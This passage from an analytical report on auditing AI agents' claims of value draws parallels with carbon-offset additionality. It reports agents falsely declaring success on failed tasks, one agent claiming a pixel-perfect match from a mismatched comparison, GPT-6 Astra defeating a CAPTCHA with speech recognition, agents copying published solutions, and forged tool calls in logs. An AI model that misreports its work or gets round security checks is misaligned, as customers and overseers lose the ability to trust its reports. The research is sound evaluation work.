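For many jobs, the auditor can inspect the result directly instead of relying on the agent's account. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) did this for agents controlling simulated robots on 30 tasks, such as inserting a graphics card or finding a fake coin with a balance. The agents were Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, and Codex, running GPT-6 Astra. Each agent had to decide when it had finished. A separate scorer then judged the outcome from the recorded movements, and the agent never saw the verdict.

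When Claude Code failed a task, it still declared success 82.1 percent of the time, and Codex did so 70.9 percent of the time. A customer who pays per completed task needs to know what share of completion claims are false. That share was much lower, at 26.0 percent for Claude Code and 21.8 percent for Codex. In 100 attempts, Claude Code would claim about 95 completions, of which about 70 would be real. Paying for every claim would therefore give an over-crediting ratio of about 1.35 for Claude Code and 1.28 for Codex.

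The agents had often received evidence that they had failed. For 23 of the tasks, the researchers took the last camera images the agent had received and showed them to a model with no history of the attempt. This model recognized 70.2 percent of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9 percent of Codex's. For Codex, the judge was the same underlying model as the agent. Showing the end state to a model without the agent's history is therefore an easy first check, although model judges are much worse at spotting false success on tau2-bench, a simulated customer-service test.

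The final result needs its own check, even when each step has been checked. A robot can grip every domino properly and still space them so badly that the row won't fall. Bai and colleagues added automatic checks that told the agent whether each grasp or placement had worked, and these agreed with human labels 88.6 percent of the time. The agent failed 16 of 60 attempts both with and without the checks. Without them, 14 of the failures (87.5 percent) ended in a claim of success, compared with 13 (81.2 percent) with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

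In software, the usual evidence is a test, but a test shows a change only if it fails without the agent's work. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) applies this rule to reviewing patches, which are proposed changes to code. In one example, the web framework Django gave uploaded files inconsistent access permissions. A model wrote a test for the problem, and the reviewers' software ran the test, which failed on the old code and passed on the agent's patch. The two results show that the patch changed the behaviour in question.

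Many real tests don't meet this standard. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' attempts to make software faster, looked at fixes that projects had accepted. In 17 of the 28 fixes that came with tests, the tests also passed on the unfixed code. Those tests were not evidence of a speed-up, though they may have guarded against breaking something.

A grader can be tested the same way. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) built a benchmark of 100 programming tasks and confirmed that each grader gave full marks to a reference solution and zero to both the untouched code and a change that did nothing. For nearly half the tasks, the grader also had to classify other patches correctly, including lazy and deliberately deceptive ones. A company could check its own acceptance tests this way before an agent starts work.

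The customer, not the agent, should choose the evidence. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 failed tasks from one pairing of model and harness. The agent produced a final report for 35 of them, and in all 35 it said it had verified every requirement.

One of these tasks was to design a game-console chip whose video output matched a reference picture exactly. The agent didn't have the reference, so it built its own model of the console to compare against. After fixing most of the mismatch, it compared frame 60 of its model with frame 40 of the chip's output, found no difference, and reported a pixel-perfect match. The grader found 123 of 61,440 pixels wrong. The harness had prompted the agent to check its work again, but the agent spent seven more turns repeating the same faulty comparison.

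Nobody had told the agent how the grader would judge the picture. The same model in a different harness hadn't been told either, but it fixed the remaining defect and passed. A customer can reduce the risk by specifying the comparison in advance, including which frames to use, and having someone other than the agent run it.

### Did the agent use permitted means?

A correct end state doesn't show how the agent reached it. In another of Li and colleagues' tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran into a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep automated programs out. In three different harnesses, the agent stopped and asked the user to complete it. Two of the runs ended there and scored zero. The third harness automatically prompted the agent twice to continue. The agent then installed speech-recognition software, transcribed the audio version of the test, got past it and finished the task, for which it received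 full marks. A company that paid based only on the end state would have paid for the run that defeated a security check, but not for the two that left the decision to a person.

An agent can also look up the answer. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) collect cases in which agents copied a fix from a project's later history or found a benchmark's solutions online. Some benchmarks now penalize this. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the programming benchmark of the same name, which allows ordinary internet use but gives zero to runs flagged for consulting sources that contain the solution.

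Kirgis and colleagues argue that an evaluation is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, where a shortcut may not be available. This concern matters less in a payment audit, because a customer with a broken program may not care where the fix came from, and copying a published fix may be what a sensible engineer would do. The auditor still needs a rule that the customer set beforehand, such as "use public sources, but don't bypass access controls". Otherwise the two sides will argue about which methods were allowed after they have seen the result.

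Applying such a rule requires the agent's log, a full record of its instructions, actions and outputs. Kirgis and colleagues recommend that the auditor decide what question the log analysis should answer, confirm that the logs contain the necessary information, have people check a sample of the labels, and then compare how often the behaviour occurs in successes and in failures. The second step is easy to neglect, but without the original instructions, for example, nobody can tell a forbidden shortcut from a permitted one. The agent should also have no way to edit the log. An investigation of a 2026 break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, cited by Smyth and colleagues, found clear evidence of forged tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

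Logs can also show that an agent deserved more credit. Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 models on tau-Bench Airline, where an agent handles simulated airline customers. They judged 25 of the 50 tasks to be faulty: nine had answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. The models solved an average of 40.0 percent of the other 25 tasks on all five attempts, compared with 20.8 percent of the full set.

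That doubling results partly from the method. The researchers began their search with tasks that nearly every agent failed, and the two averages imply that models consistently solved under 2 percent of the tasks removed. Removing half the tasks will always roughly double the score if models solve almost none of the removed ones. The conclusion therefore depends on whether those tasks were faulty and not just hard, and the researchers did check each one by hand.

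The main objection to reading logs is the cost. A long log can run to a million tokens, and an auditor who uses a model to read it may need several passes to get the instructions right. The model may also make its own mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one specified behaviour is much easier than doing the original task, and that a close reading of a few logs is worth more than extra test runs. Their argument is convincing for narrow questions. OverclaimBench compares the files an agent opened with the files it was assigned, which requires no model, so a company could run this check on every job. Whether the agent cheated is much harder to check automatically, so it makes sense to save that question for a sample of jobs or for the most expensive ones.

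### Would the person who asked accept the result?

An AI agent's work can pass its tests and still be rejected. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied this in March 2026 using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. Its automatic grader runs tests on each patch. METR asked four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 patches by AI agents for three of the projects. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one. According to METR's *Notes*, maintainers would have turned down roughly half the patches that passed the tests.

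Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent with human work too, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of these. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rate by 0.68, so that 100 percent would mean the agents' patches were accepted as often as the human ones. The grader's pass rate needed no correction, because all the human patches pass the grader.

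An agent close to the study's averages writes patches that pass the grader on 58 percent of problems and would satisfy a maintainer on 23 percent, a gap of 35 percentage points. Maintainers reject some patches no matter who wrote them, and dividing 23 by 0.68 to adjust for this gives an acceptance rate of 34 percent. The adjusted gap is 24 points, which is METR's headline figure, so about a third of the raw gap was due to how maintainers treat anyone's patches.

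METR's error margins don't include the uncertainty in the correction itself. With only 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 81 percent. For the same agent, the gap would then be between roughly 16 and 30 points, which is substantial even at the lower end.

Almost all of the grader's mistakes favoured the agents. Maintainers reviewed a small set of patches that had failed the tests and found a valid one for only 1 of 27 problems. They also rejected patches that had passed, some for poor style and others because they broke other code or didn't fix the problem.

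METR warns against reading this as a limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after the maintainer's comments, and better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks, on old problems from only three projects. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now well behind the best current models. METR found weak evidence that acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores, but the difference was not statistically significant when METR looked only at models that were the best available when released.

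METR's *Notes* up to mid-November 2026 include no repeat of the study with newer models. The nearest substitutes are benchmarks that build maintainers' standards into the grader. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, had more than 20 maintainers write marking criteria for its benchmark, described in *Introducing FrontierCode*. A patch scores zero if it has any "blocker", a fault that would stop a maintainer from merging it. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), an October update with larger tasks and stricter criteria, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 percent and GPT-6 Astra 42.8 percent. The same two models led on Pigott's benchmark, which also uses blockers, with 67.3 and 63.7 percent.

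Judging by these scores, strong models still often produce work that a maintainer would send back, at least on hard tasks. We can't tell from the scores whether METR's 24-point gap has narrowed, because Pigott deliberately chose tasks that were hard for current models and both benchmarks give partial credit. A score of 45 percent therefore doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 45 percent of the patches. To measure the gap again, maintainers would have to review patches from current models that had already passed an ordinary grader.

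A maintainer's acceptance of a fix doesn't prove that it worked either. *Merged, Not Measured* timed 30 of the performance fixes that maintainers had merged. Nine either brought no significant gain on the main workload or made the program slower. A maintainer can judge from reading a patch whether the code is clear and fits the project, but a customer paying for speed needs to time the old and new versions.

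## Estimate what would have happened without the agent

An agent may really have resolved 700 support tickets and still have added little. If the support staff would have resolved 650 of them by the end of the week without the agent, it added 50. The 650 is the baseline, and the auditor has to estimate it.

### What counts as additional

A result is additional if it would not have occurred without the agent. To judge this, the auditor must first decide which outcome to count, by what date, and what would have taken the agent's place. Suppose an agent processes 1,000 invoices that clerks would otherwise have processed the same week. The agent did not increase the number of invoices processed that week, but it may have freed 200 hours of the clerks' time. A client paying per invoice would be paying for something the agent did not increase.

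For a set of tasks that each succeed (1) or fail (0), the calculation is:

additional result = sum over all tasks of (outcome with the agent − outcome without it)

An agent might handle 100 support tickets, of which 50 would be resolved with or without it and 25 would stay open either way. Another 20 are resolved only with the agent. The last five would have been resolved without it, but the agent gives a wrong answer that the customer believes. The agent's report shows 70 resolved tickets, while the additional result is 20 − 5, or 15. The over-crediting ratio is 70 / 15, or about 4.7.

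Additionality matters when measuring an agent's benefit, but not when testing its ability. An agent that repairs a program has shown that it can repair that program, even if every engineer in the company could have done the same. How much the agent adds depends as much on the company as on the agent, so a very capable agent adds little to a team that already does the work well, and a mediocre one can add a lot where nobody was doing it.

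The answer also depends on the baseline. Suppose that, for the same 100 tickets, 30 customers would solve the problem themselves if nobody replied, the existing staff would resolve 55, and a cheaper chatbot would resolve 66:

| Baseline | Resolved without the agent | Additional result | Claim that needs this baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent that does nothing | 30 | 40 | The agent's score reflects work it did |
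| The existing process | 55 | 15 | Introducing the agent improved the service |
| The best available alternative | 66 | 4 | The company should buy this agent and not another product |

The same agent added 40, 15 or 4 resolutions depending on the baseline, so a claim of benefit is hard to interpret unless the vendor says which baseline it used. The comparison that gives 4 should also include prices, because four extra resolutions may not justify a much larger bill.

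### A test that an idle program can pass

The do-nothing baseline is the easiest to run, and it can expose a faulty test. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks, including tau-bench, which has retail and airline tasks. Its grader mainly checks whether the database ends up in the correct state. Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged, so a program that returns an empty response also passes.

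The idle program passed 38 percent of the airline tasks and 6 percent of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o had scored 35 percent on the airline tasks. The agent must have failed some of the impossible requests, presumably by granting them, and it probably completed some bookings that the idle program could not.

The idle program passes 19 of the 50 airline tasks, or 38%, but subtracting 38 percentage points from an agent's score doesn't exactly correct for this. If an agent passes 30 tasks, at least 11 of its successes required it to do something, and more did if it failed any of the 19. It's better to report results separately for those 19 tasks and the other 31, and to check that the agent told the customer why it refused.

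Only one of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed came with results for a trivial agent, which affects how later scores should be read. For example, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models on nine benchmarks and used the original tau-bench airline tasks for customer service. A reader should compare its airline scores with the trivial agent's 38 percent, not with zero.

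The agent's setup has to match too. Kapoor and colleagues first used an agent from tau-bench's official code that gives the model worked examples. After spending about $1,000, they discovered that the examples included tasks from the test. They threw out those results and kept the ones from a general-purpose agent. They also note that a newer version, tau2-bench, addresses several known problems with the tasks and scoring, so airline scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

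A simple script is another useful baseline. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines a test in which agents download trade records from an unreliable data service, remove duplicates and submit the result. Kimi and Claude each scored 97.5 out of 100, while a script with no language model scored 96.8.

This happened for two reasons. The harness already retried failed downloads, removed duplicates and submitted the records, which left the models little to do. The grader checked the submission's format but didn't compare the records with the true ones, so an invented set scored as well as the correct set. Zhang and colleagues then moved those tasks from the harness to the models and graded the records rather than the format. The scores of eight models that had looked alike now ranged from 0.974 out of 1 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for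 two older open models.

Both sets of scores can be useful to a buyer. The first shows that the choice of model makes almost no difference when the harness does the work, so a company using that harness might as well pick the cheapest model. The second shows that the models differ greatly in ability.

### Solving the problem or finding the answer

A log can reveal that an agent opened a page containing the solution, but not whether the agent would have succeeded without it. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, built a test called AcquaBench to find this out. The same model answers the same question under three conditions:

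1. No answer supplied: the model can search only the documents that the benchmark intends it to use.
2. Correct answer supplied: one document also contains a sentence giving the right answer.
3. Wrong answer supplied: the document and sentence are the same, but the answer is a false one of the same type and similar length.

One question was who wrote the screenplay for Alain Resnais's second film. Without help, the model named the wrong people. When a name was planted, the model gave that name, whether it was the correct one, Alain Robbe-Grillet, or a false one.

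The main test used 135 questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia, each asked through four slightly different search tools:

| Model | No answer supplied | Correct answer supplied | Wrong answer supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% |

Seeing a wrong answer lowered the models' scores by 7 or 8 points. This shows that they sometimes copied what they found, since the benefit of an extra document alone would have been the same whether its answer was right or wrong. But most of their successes did not depend on copying. The largest model scored 83.3 percent with the right answer available and 72.0 percent without it, so about six in seven of its successes would have happened anyway. An auditor who disqualified every run in which the answer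 appeared would give the agent too little credit.

The planted answers also hid a difference in ability. The larger Qwen model led the smaller one by 5 points when both had to work out the answers, but the lead disappeared when both could look them up.

Luo and Peng also tried to detect copying by searching the logs for a single document that matched both the question and the model's answer. This worked well when one document gave the whole answer. In a smaller test with 36 questions, they split the answer across two documents. The two models tested still scored 12 and 15 points higher with the correct answer than with the wrong one, but the detector now tended to rate copied answers as less suspicious than honest ones. Searching logs for one page with the full solution will miss an agent that assembles the solution from several pages.

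These models are small and date from 2024, and the questions come from one benchmark and mostly have short answers. We therefore can't use the results to estimate how often today's agents depend on answers they find. The method should still work with newer agents, since an auditor can block a suspect page and run the task again. In a payment audit, the auditor would also need to know whether the company's own staff would have found the same page.

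### Why the investment test is easy to pass

Nobody can observe the same wind farm both with and without income from credits, so carbon programmes often assess additionality by calculation, using the stricter definition from the first section, which is based on that income. They usually use an investment test. The developer calculates the project's internal rate of return, roughly the yearly return on the money invested, with and without income from credits. The project passes if the return is below a benchmark without the credits and above it with them.

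Suppose a project costs 100 million yuan, runs for 20 years and faces a benchmark of 9.5 percent. The developer forecasts net income of 11 million yuan a year, a return of about 9.1 percent. Credits worth another 1 million a year raise the return to 10.3 percent, so the project passes. But if the developer left out 0.5 million a year in savings, less than 5 percent of the full income, the return without credits was really 9.7 percent. The project would have been worth building anyway and should not have passed.

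Badgley and Chay, in *Evidence of non-additional pig manure offset projects* (April 2026), found such omissions in Chinese projects that capture and burn methane from manure. Many of these projects use the heat or electricity on the farm. Of 74 projects with enough data, 49 planned to use this energy but left the savings out of the investment test. For each one, they compared the likely savings with the extra income the developer said the project needed.

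One project covered eight farms in Guangdong province. Based on government statistics on energy costs, the farms would spend about 12.9 million yuan a year on electricity, and the project's generators could supply all of it. By the developer's figures, the project would have paid for itself without credits if fertilizer sales had been 3.46 million yuan higher, an increase of 17.46 percent from 19.8 million yuan. Saving a little over a quarter of the electricity bill would have provided the same amount. The registry had already issued about 700,000 credits to the project.

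In total, 18 of the 74 projects failed the test once the savings were included. They make up 24 percent of the projects but 31 percent of the credits the group expected to earn each year.

The true share could be higher. At another project, the developer's documents implied that the electricity was worth over 16 million yuan a year, almost five times what the project needed. Badgley and Chay still counted it as additional, because the government statistics implied that those farms spent only 1.86 million yuan on energy. The share could also be lower, since no developer reported exactly how much of the energy the farms would use. When the researchers used 2024 statistics instead of 2021 ones, the share of credits fell only slightly, to 28 percent, but nine projects changed category. The result for the group is therefore more reliable than the classification of any one project.

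Checking the developer's arithmetic can only catch mistakes that are in the documents. In *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025) looked instead at what other investors did. They studied 1,346 wind farms in India, 476 of which had registered for credits under the Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations programme that lets richer countries count emissions reductions in developing countries towards their own targets.

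For each subsidized farm, the researchers looked for an unsubsidized one in the same state and year that was smaller, had less wind and was farther from a grid connection. If investors built the worse farm without a subsidy, they would very likely have built the better one without it too. For example, a 91.8-megawatt farm at Jangi in Gujarat received a subsidy in 2011. Developers completed an unsubsidized 7.5-megawatt farm ten miles away the same year, on a less windy site 3 miles farther from the nearest substation.

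Calel and colleagues found such a comparison for 257 of the 476 subsidized farms, and those 257 accounted for 52 percent of the approved credits. They treat this as a minimum, because a farm could be profitable without a subsidy even if it had no obviously worse neighbour. As in the forest studies, the main objection is that the sites might differ in some hidden way. They repeated the comparison within villages, turbine manufacturers, size classes and types of developer, and concluded that a hidden difference could overturn the result only if it correlated almost perfectly with which farms were subsidized.

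Calel and colleagues also calculated that a lottery would have sent fewer credits to these farms. The investment test was supposed to screen out the most profitable projects, but the programme favoured them. They suggest that the Indian authorities preferred large farms in good locations because these contributed more to development goals, and that the programme's board had little ability to check or reject projects. They add that developers often supplied subjective arguments or left out the data behind their calculations.

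A business case for an agent can have the same weakness. A manager who wants to keep an agent may write that the department would otherwise have hired two more people. Nobody can check this directly, and the manager might make it look plausible just by leaving out a software upgrade that was already due and could have reduced the need for new staff. Checking whether similar departments without the agent hired more people is more informative.

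### Felt and measured speed

The people who use an agent may also misjudge how much it helps, even when they have nothing to gain. METR, whose study of software maintainers we covered in the previous section, ran a randomized trial of AI tools between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced developers, according to Fortune. The developers listed tasks on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task.

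Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. A vendor that charged for time saved, using the developers' own estimates, would have billed them even though AI slowed them down.

METR (2026) published a follow-up in February, based on a second trial that began in August 2025. In that trial, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI and the new ones 4 percent less, but both confidence intervals included zero. The intervals ran from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more for the returning developers, and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the new ones.

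METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join the trial, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to 9 hours and the other five to 2 hours, so it saves 45 of the 100 hours. If the developer submits only the first five to the trial, the measured saving will be 10 percent instead of 45 percent. Random assignment doesn't correct this error, because it covers only the tasks the developer submitted.

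Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the slowest tasks, the ones they finished would make working without AI look faster than it was. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the refusals worse, and developers who ran several agents at once had trouble recording how long each task took. METR thinks the estimates probably understate the benefit and that AI was more helpful in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls the data very weak evidence of how much more.

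Assigning each developer to do all their tasks either with or without AI would prevent them from holding back individual tasks, but METR expects that more people would refuse to take part and that the trial would be less able to detect an effect. Researchers could also choose the tasks themselves, although these may not resemble the developers' normal work. Neither trial shows how much today's agents speed up developers, and the bias will get worse as people rely more on agents.

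### Four ways to estimate the baseline

An auditor has four main options:

| Procedure | What it compares | What has to be true | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the task | The same task with and without the agent | The auditor can restore the starting conditions | Doing the work twice |
| Random holdout | Randomly chosen cases with and without the agent | One case doesn't affect another | Some cases miss out on the agent's help |
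| Staggered introduction | Teams that have the agent and teams still waiting for it | Both would otherwise have changed by the same amount | Delay, and often too few teams |
| Matched cases | The agent's cases and similar ones handled another way | No important hidden differences | Little money, but the result is the least certain |

**Rerunning the task** without the agent can show which particular successes were additional, whereas the other methods give only an average. This can't be done with a forest. In the example of 100 tickets, comparing averages would show the net gain of 15 but not the five customers whom the agent misled. If the existing process involves people, the auditor needs someone who hasn't seen the agent's solution to redo the task. Redoing 50 two-hour jobs would take 100 hours.

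One rerun is rarely enough, because agents can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Zhang and colleagues generated each test from a numbered seed, so that every model faced the same faults in the data service. GPT-4o ranked fifth of eight on average, but its worst score was zero, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, never scored below 0.787. Repeating runs can be expensive. Kapoor and colleagues ran most tests only once. Their 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, less than $2 each, but they estimated that testing Claude Opus 4.1 on a single web benchmark would cost $20,000.

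The auditor should also change only one thing at a time. On tau-bench, Zhang and colleagues found that switching between the benchmark's own four harnesses changed the same model's score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model can also change without warning. Kapoor and colleagues report that the provider Together AI replaced its version of DeepSeek R1 with a newer one under the same name.

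Rerunning a task stops working once its environment has changed. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of 46 browser tasks in the benchmark OSWorld no longer worked because real websites had changed, which lowered one agent's measured success by 28 percentage points. Some actions can't be repeated under the same conditions. If an agent negotiates with a supplier, the supplier learns what the company will pay, which affects any second negotiation. The company can replay the negotiation with a simulated supplier, but then the baseline depends on how realistic the simulation is.

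**A random holdout** is a randomly chosen set of cases that the company handles without the agent. It suits actions that happen only once, as long as there are many similar cases. Suppose a company receives 10,000 tickets a month and sends a random 1,000 to its existing staff. The agent resolves 70 percent of its 9,000 tickets, or 6,300, and the staff resolve 62 percent of theirs. The agent's additional result is the 8-point difference applied to its 9,000 tickets, or 720 tickets. Crediting it with all 6,300 would overstate the result almost ninefold.

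With a holdout of that size, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 440 to 1,000 tickets. If the holdout had only 100 tickets, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points, and the company couldn't tell whether the agent had helped. But the larger holdout leaves about 80 customers a month without a resolution that the agent would have provided.

The company should list every ticket before the random draw, which prevents the selection that spoiled METR's second trial. It should also keep each ticket in its original group when calculating the result. If staff pass their hardest holdout tickets to the agent and the company then moves those tickets to the agent's group, the staff will appear to do better than they did. A holdout can still mislead if the agent changes how staff handle the other tickets, for example by giving them more time per ticket.

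**Staggered introduction** means giving the agent to different teams at different times, ideally in random order. It may meet less resistance because every team eventually gets the agent. Suppose the first team's unresolved tickets fall from 400 to 300 in the month after it receives the agent, while those of a team still waiting fall from 420 to 380. A before-and-after comparison would credit the agent with the first team's full reduction of 100 tickets. Subtracting the waiting team's reduction of 40 gives an estimated effect of 60.

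This assumes that the first team would also have improved by 40 without the agent. Randomizing the order in which teams get the agent makes that more plausible, but with only a few teams, one unusual month can distort the result. Teams may also put off difficult work until their agent arrives. The comparison should use teams that are still waiting, because those that already have the agent may be improving as they learn to use it. Once every team has it, the company has no teams left to compare against, so it needs to collect the data before then.

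**Matched cases** are the fallback when a company has already given the agent to everyone it wanted to, or can't assign work at random. The auditor pairs the agent's cases with similar ones that people handled, or builds a synthetic control like those in the forest studies. *Restoring credibility in carbon offsets through systematic ex post evaluation* (Delacote, Chabé-Ferret and colleagues, 2025) proposes making this kind of after-the-fact evaluation a regular part of carbon crediting. The usual danger with agents is that the company sends them the easy work. If the agent handles password resets and the staff handle billing disputes, the agent will have a higher success rate even if it adds nothing. Matching on the type of problem helps, but an experienced dispatcher may route work based on signs of difficulty that the ticket system doesn't record.

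An auditor could use Calel and colleagues' method as a rougher check on the same data. If staff resolved a harder ticket of the same type in the same week, they could probably have resolved the agent's easier one too. The comparison is weaker for tickets than for wind farms, because staff may not have had time for both. The auditor would need to know how much spare time staff had before concluding that they would have resolved the agent's ticket anyway.

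## Keep the baseline out of the hands of those it benefits

A company can use any of these procedures correctly and still get an inflated baseline if the vendor controls what goes into it. The vendor may choose among the baselines the rules allow, introduce the agent when the baseline already favours it, or change the baseline through its own conduct. Carbon markets have examples of all three, and a remedy for one often doesn't prevent the others.

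### Picking one method from several

When Rau and colleagues tested forecasts on forests that had no project, the forecasts were too low on average. But developers' baselines were far too high, probably partly because developers could choose their method. The 44 projects in Swinfield and colleagues' study used four Verra methodologies, which differed in how closely a reference area had to resemble the project. Two, used by 26 projects, allowed the reference area's exposure to the causes of deforestation to differ from the project's range by 10 percent. Another allowed 20 percent, and the last set no limit.

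Swinfield and colleagues compared the results of different methodologies for the same projects. Most developers had used a methodology that greatly overestimated the forest saved, although a different methodology, or the same one with other settings, could have given a more credible figure. For four projects, a methodology called VM0006 gave results that did not differ significantly from the independent estimates. This shows that the rules permitted more realistic baselines, although four projects are too few to show that VM0006 is accurate.

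Choosing the highest estimate inflates the baseline even if every method is unbiased. Suppose four methods are each right on average, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If a developer runs all four and keeps the largest estimate, the expected excess is:

expected excess = σ × ∫ x · 4φ(x)Φ(x)³ dx ≈ 1.03σ

φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the chance that a value drawn from it is below x. The formula has a factor of 4 because any of the four estimates could be the largest, and Φ(x) is cubed because the other three must all be below x.

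In the first section's example, the project had a baseline of 1,000 hectares, an observed loss of 600 and leakage of 100. If 1,000 is the true counterfactual and σ is 200 hectares, trying more methods has this effect:

| Methods tried | Chance that the largest estimate is too high | Expected baseline (hectares) | Expected claim divided by real saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 75% | 1,113 | 1.4 |
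| 4 | 94% | 1,206 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 1,308 | 2.0 |

The excess is smaller if the methods share data and tend to make the same mistakes. It falls by half if their errors have a correlation of 0.75.

A baseline can be inflated without anyone cheating. Four developers might each use a different method in good faith, but if investors finance only the project with the highest forecast income, that project's baseline will be just as inflated as one exaggerated on purpose.

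Picking among unbiased methods probably doesn't explain all the over-crediting. In the 17 projects whose errors Swinfield and colleagues traced, claimed savings exceeded estimated savings by 0.77 percentage points a year. For picking alone to produce that gap, the typical forecasting error would have to be about 0.75 points, roughly four times what the projects saved. Some of the methods were probably biased too, since their reference areas were easier to reach than the projects.

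### Joining when the baseline is already favourable

California's forest offset programme awards credits to forests that store more carbon than a regional average. Landowners don't set the average, but they decide whether to join.

If half the forest in a region naturally stores 200 tonnes of carbon per hectare and the other half stores 100, a baseline set at the regional average is 150. An owner of the denser forest starts 50 tonnes above the baseline and can earn credits without changing anything. An owner of the sparser forest would have to add 50 tonnes before earning any, and so stays out. The baseline is correct for the region but too low for every forest enrolled, a problem economists call adverse selection. Because the baseline measures stored carbon rather than lost forest, setting it too low inflates the credits.

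Researchers compared the programme's project records with detailed forest inventories and estimated that it had issued 30.0 million tonnes of excess credits, worth about $410 million. That was 29.4 percent of the credits they analysed (90 percent confidence interval: 20.1 to 37.8 percent). If nothing else was wrong with those credits, the over-crediting ratio was about 1.4. We can't tell from this figure whether owners looked for forests that the average described inaccurately.

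Timing can have the same effect. Swinfield and colleagues warn about this in newer schemes that set a baseline for a whole jurisdiction, such as a province, from its past deforestation. Suppose ten provinces each lost 100,000 hectares a year in the past. With no new policy, five will now lose 80,000 and five 120,000. If only the provinces that expect a fall enrol, they can together claim to have saved 100,000 hectares a year without saving any.

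According to Swinfield and colleagues, enrolling provinces at random would avoid systematic bias. That is true of the baselines, but the credits could still be biased. If the scheme gives no credits to a province whose losses rise, and doesn't subtract the increase from other provinces' credits, it will pay for the same 100,000 hectares even if all ten provinces enrol.

### Making waste in order to destroy it

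HFC-23 is a potent greenhouse gas that factories produce as waste when they make the refrigerant HCFC-22. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, the UN programme that also credited the Indian wind farms, factories could earn credits by destroying it. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for destroying it. The amount of refrigerant they made also seemed to depend mainly on the programme's rules.

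Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss later found the same problem in Russia, under a related scheme for industrialized countries. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* describes a plant in Perm that made sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), a gas used in electrical equipment. The plant's waste SF6 rose from 2 percent of its useful SF6 before it could earn credits to 16.9 percent between 2008 and 2010, when it could. Useful production at the Russian plants did not rise to match the extra waste.

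Schneider estimated that the plants received 28 to 33 million excess credits. Yeo (2015) reports in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* that the four Russian plants in the study had earned 54 million credits in total. If both figures cover the same plants, more than half the credits were excess.

The plants had a strong incentive because each tonne they destroyed earned thousands of credits, which could be worth more than the destruction cost. They also faced little supervision. Yeo reports that the host country approved projects and issued the credits itself, and that 97 percent of the scheme's credits had no international oversight. Russia removed the safeguards at three of the four plants and never applied any at the fourth.

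The amount of HFC-23 waste differed between periods with and without credits, which is harder to explain by a technical cause than a rise at one plant might be. But the projects also did some good, since HFC-23 destruction had the highest share of real reductions in Probst and colleagues' meta-analysis.

The error was assuming that the plants would have produced the same amount of waste gas without the credits. Checking that the gas had been destroyed would not have exposed this error, because the plants did destroy it. Schneider proposed replacing the assumption with an ambitious emission benchmark. For every 100 tonnes of useful SF6, the Perm plant produced 16.9 tonnes of waste and could claim credits for destroying all of it. With a benchmark fixed at the old rate of 2 percent, it could have claimed credits for only 2 tonnes, and any extra waste would have cost money to destroy without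 earning credits.

A benchmark per tonne of product still rewards a plant for making more of the product, so the scheme would also need to limit how much production counts. If the benchmark is the industry average, plants that already produce less waste can join and earn credits without changing anything, as in California. Setting the benchmark lower than most plants achieve reduces that risk, but some real reductions would earn no credits.

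### How an agent's baseline can go wrong

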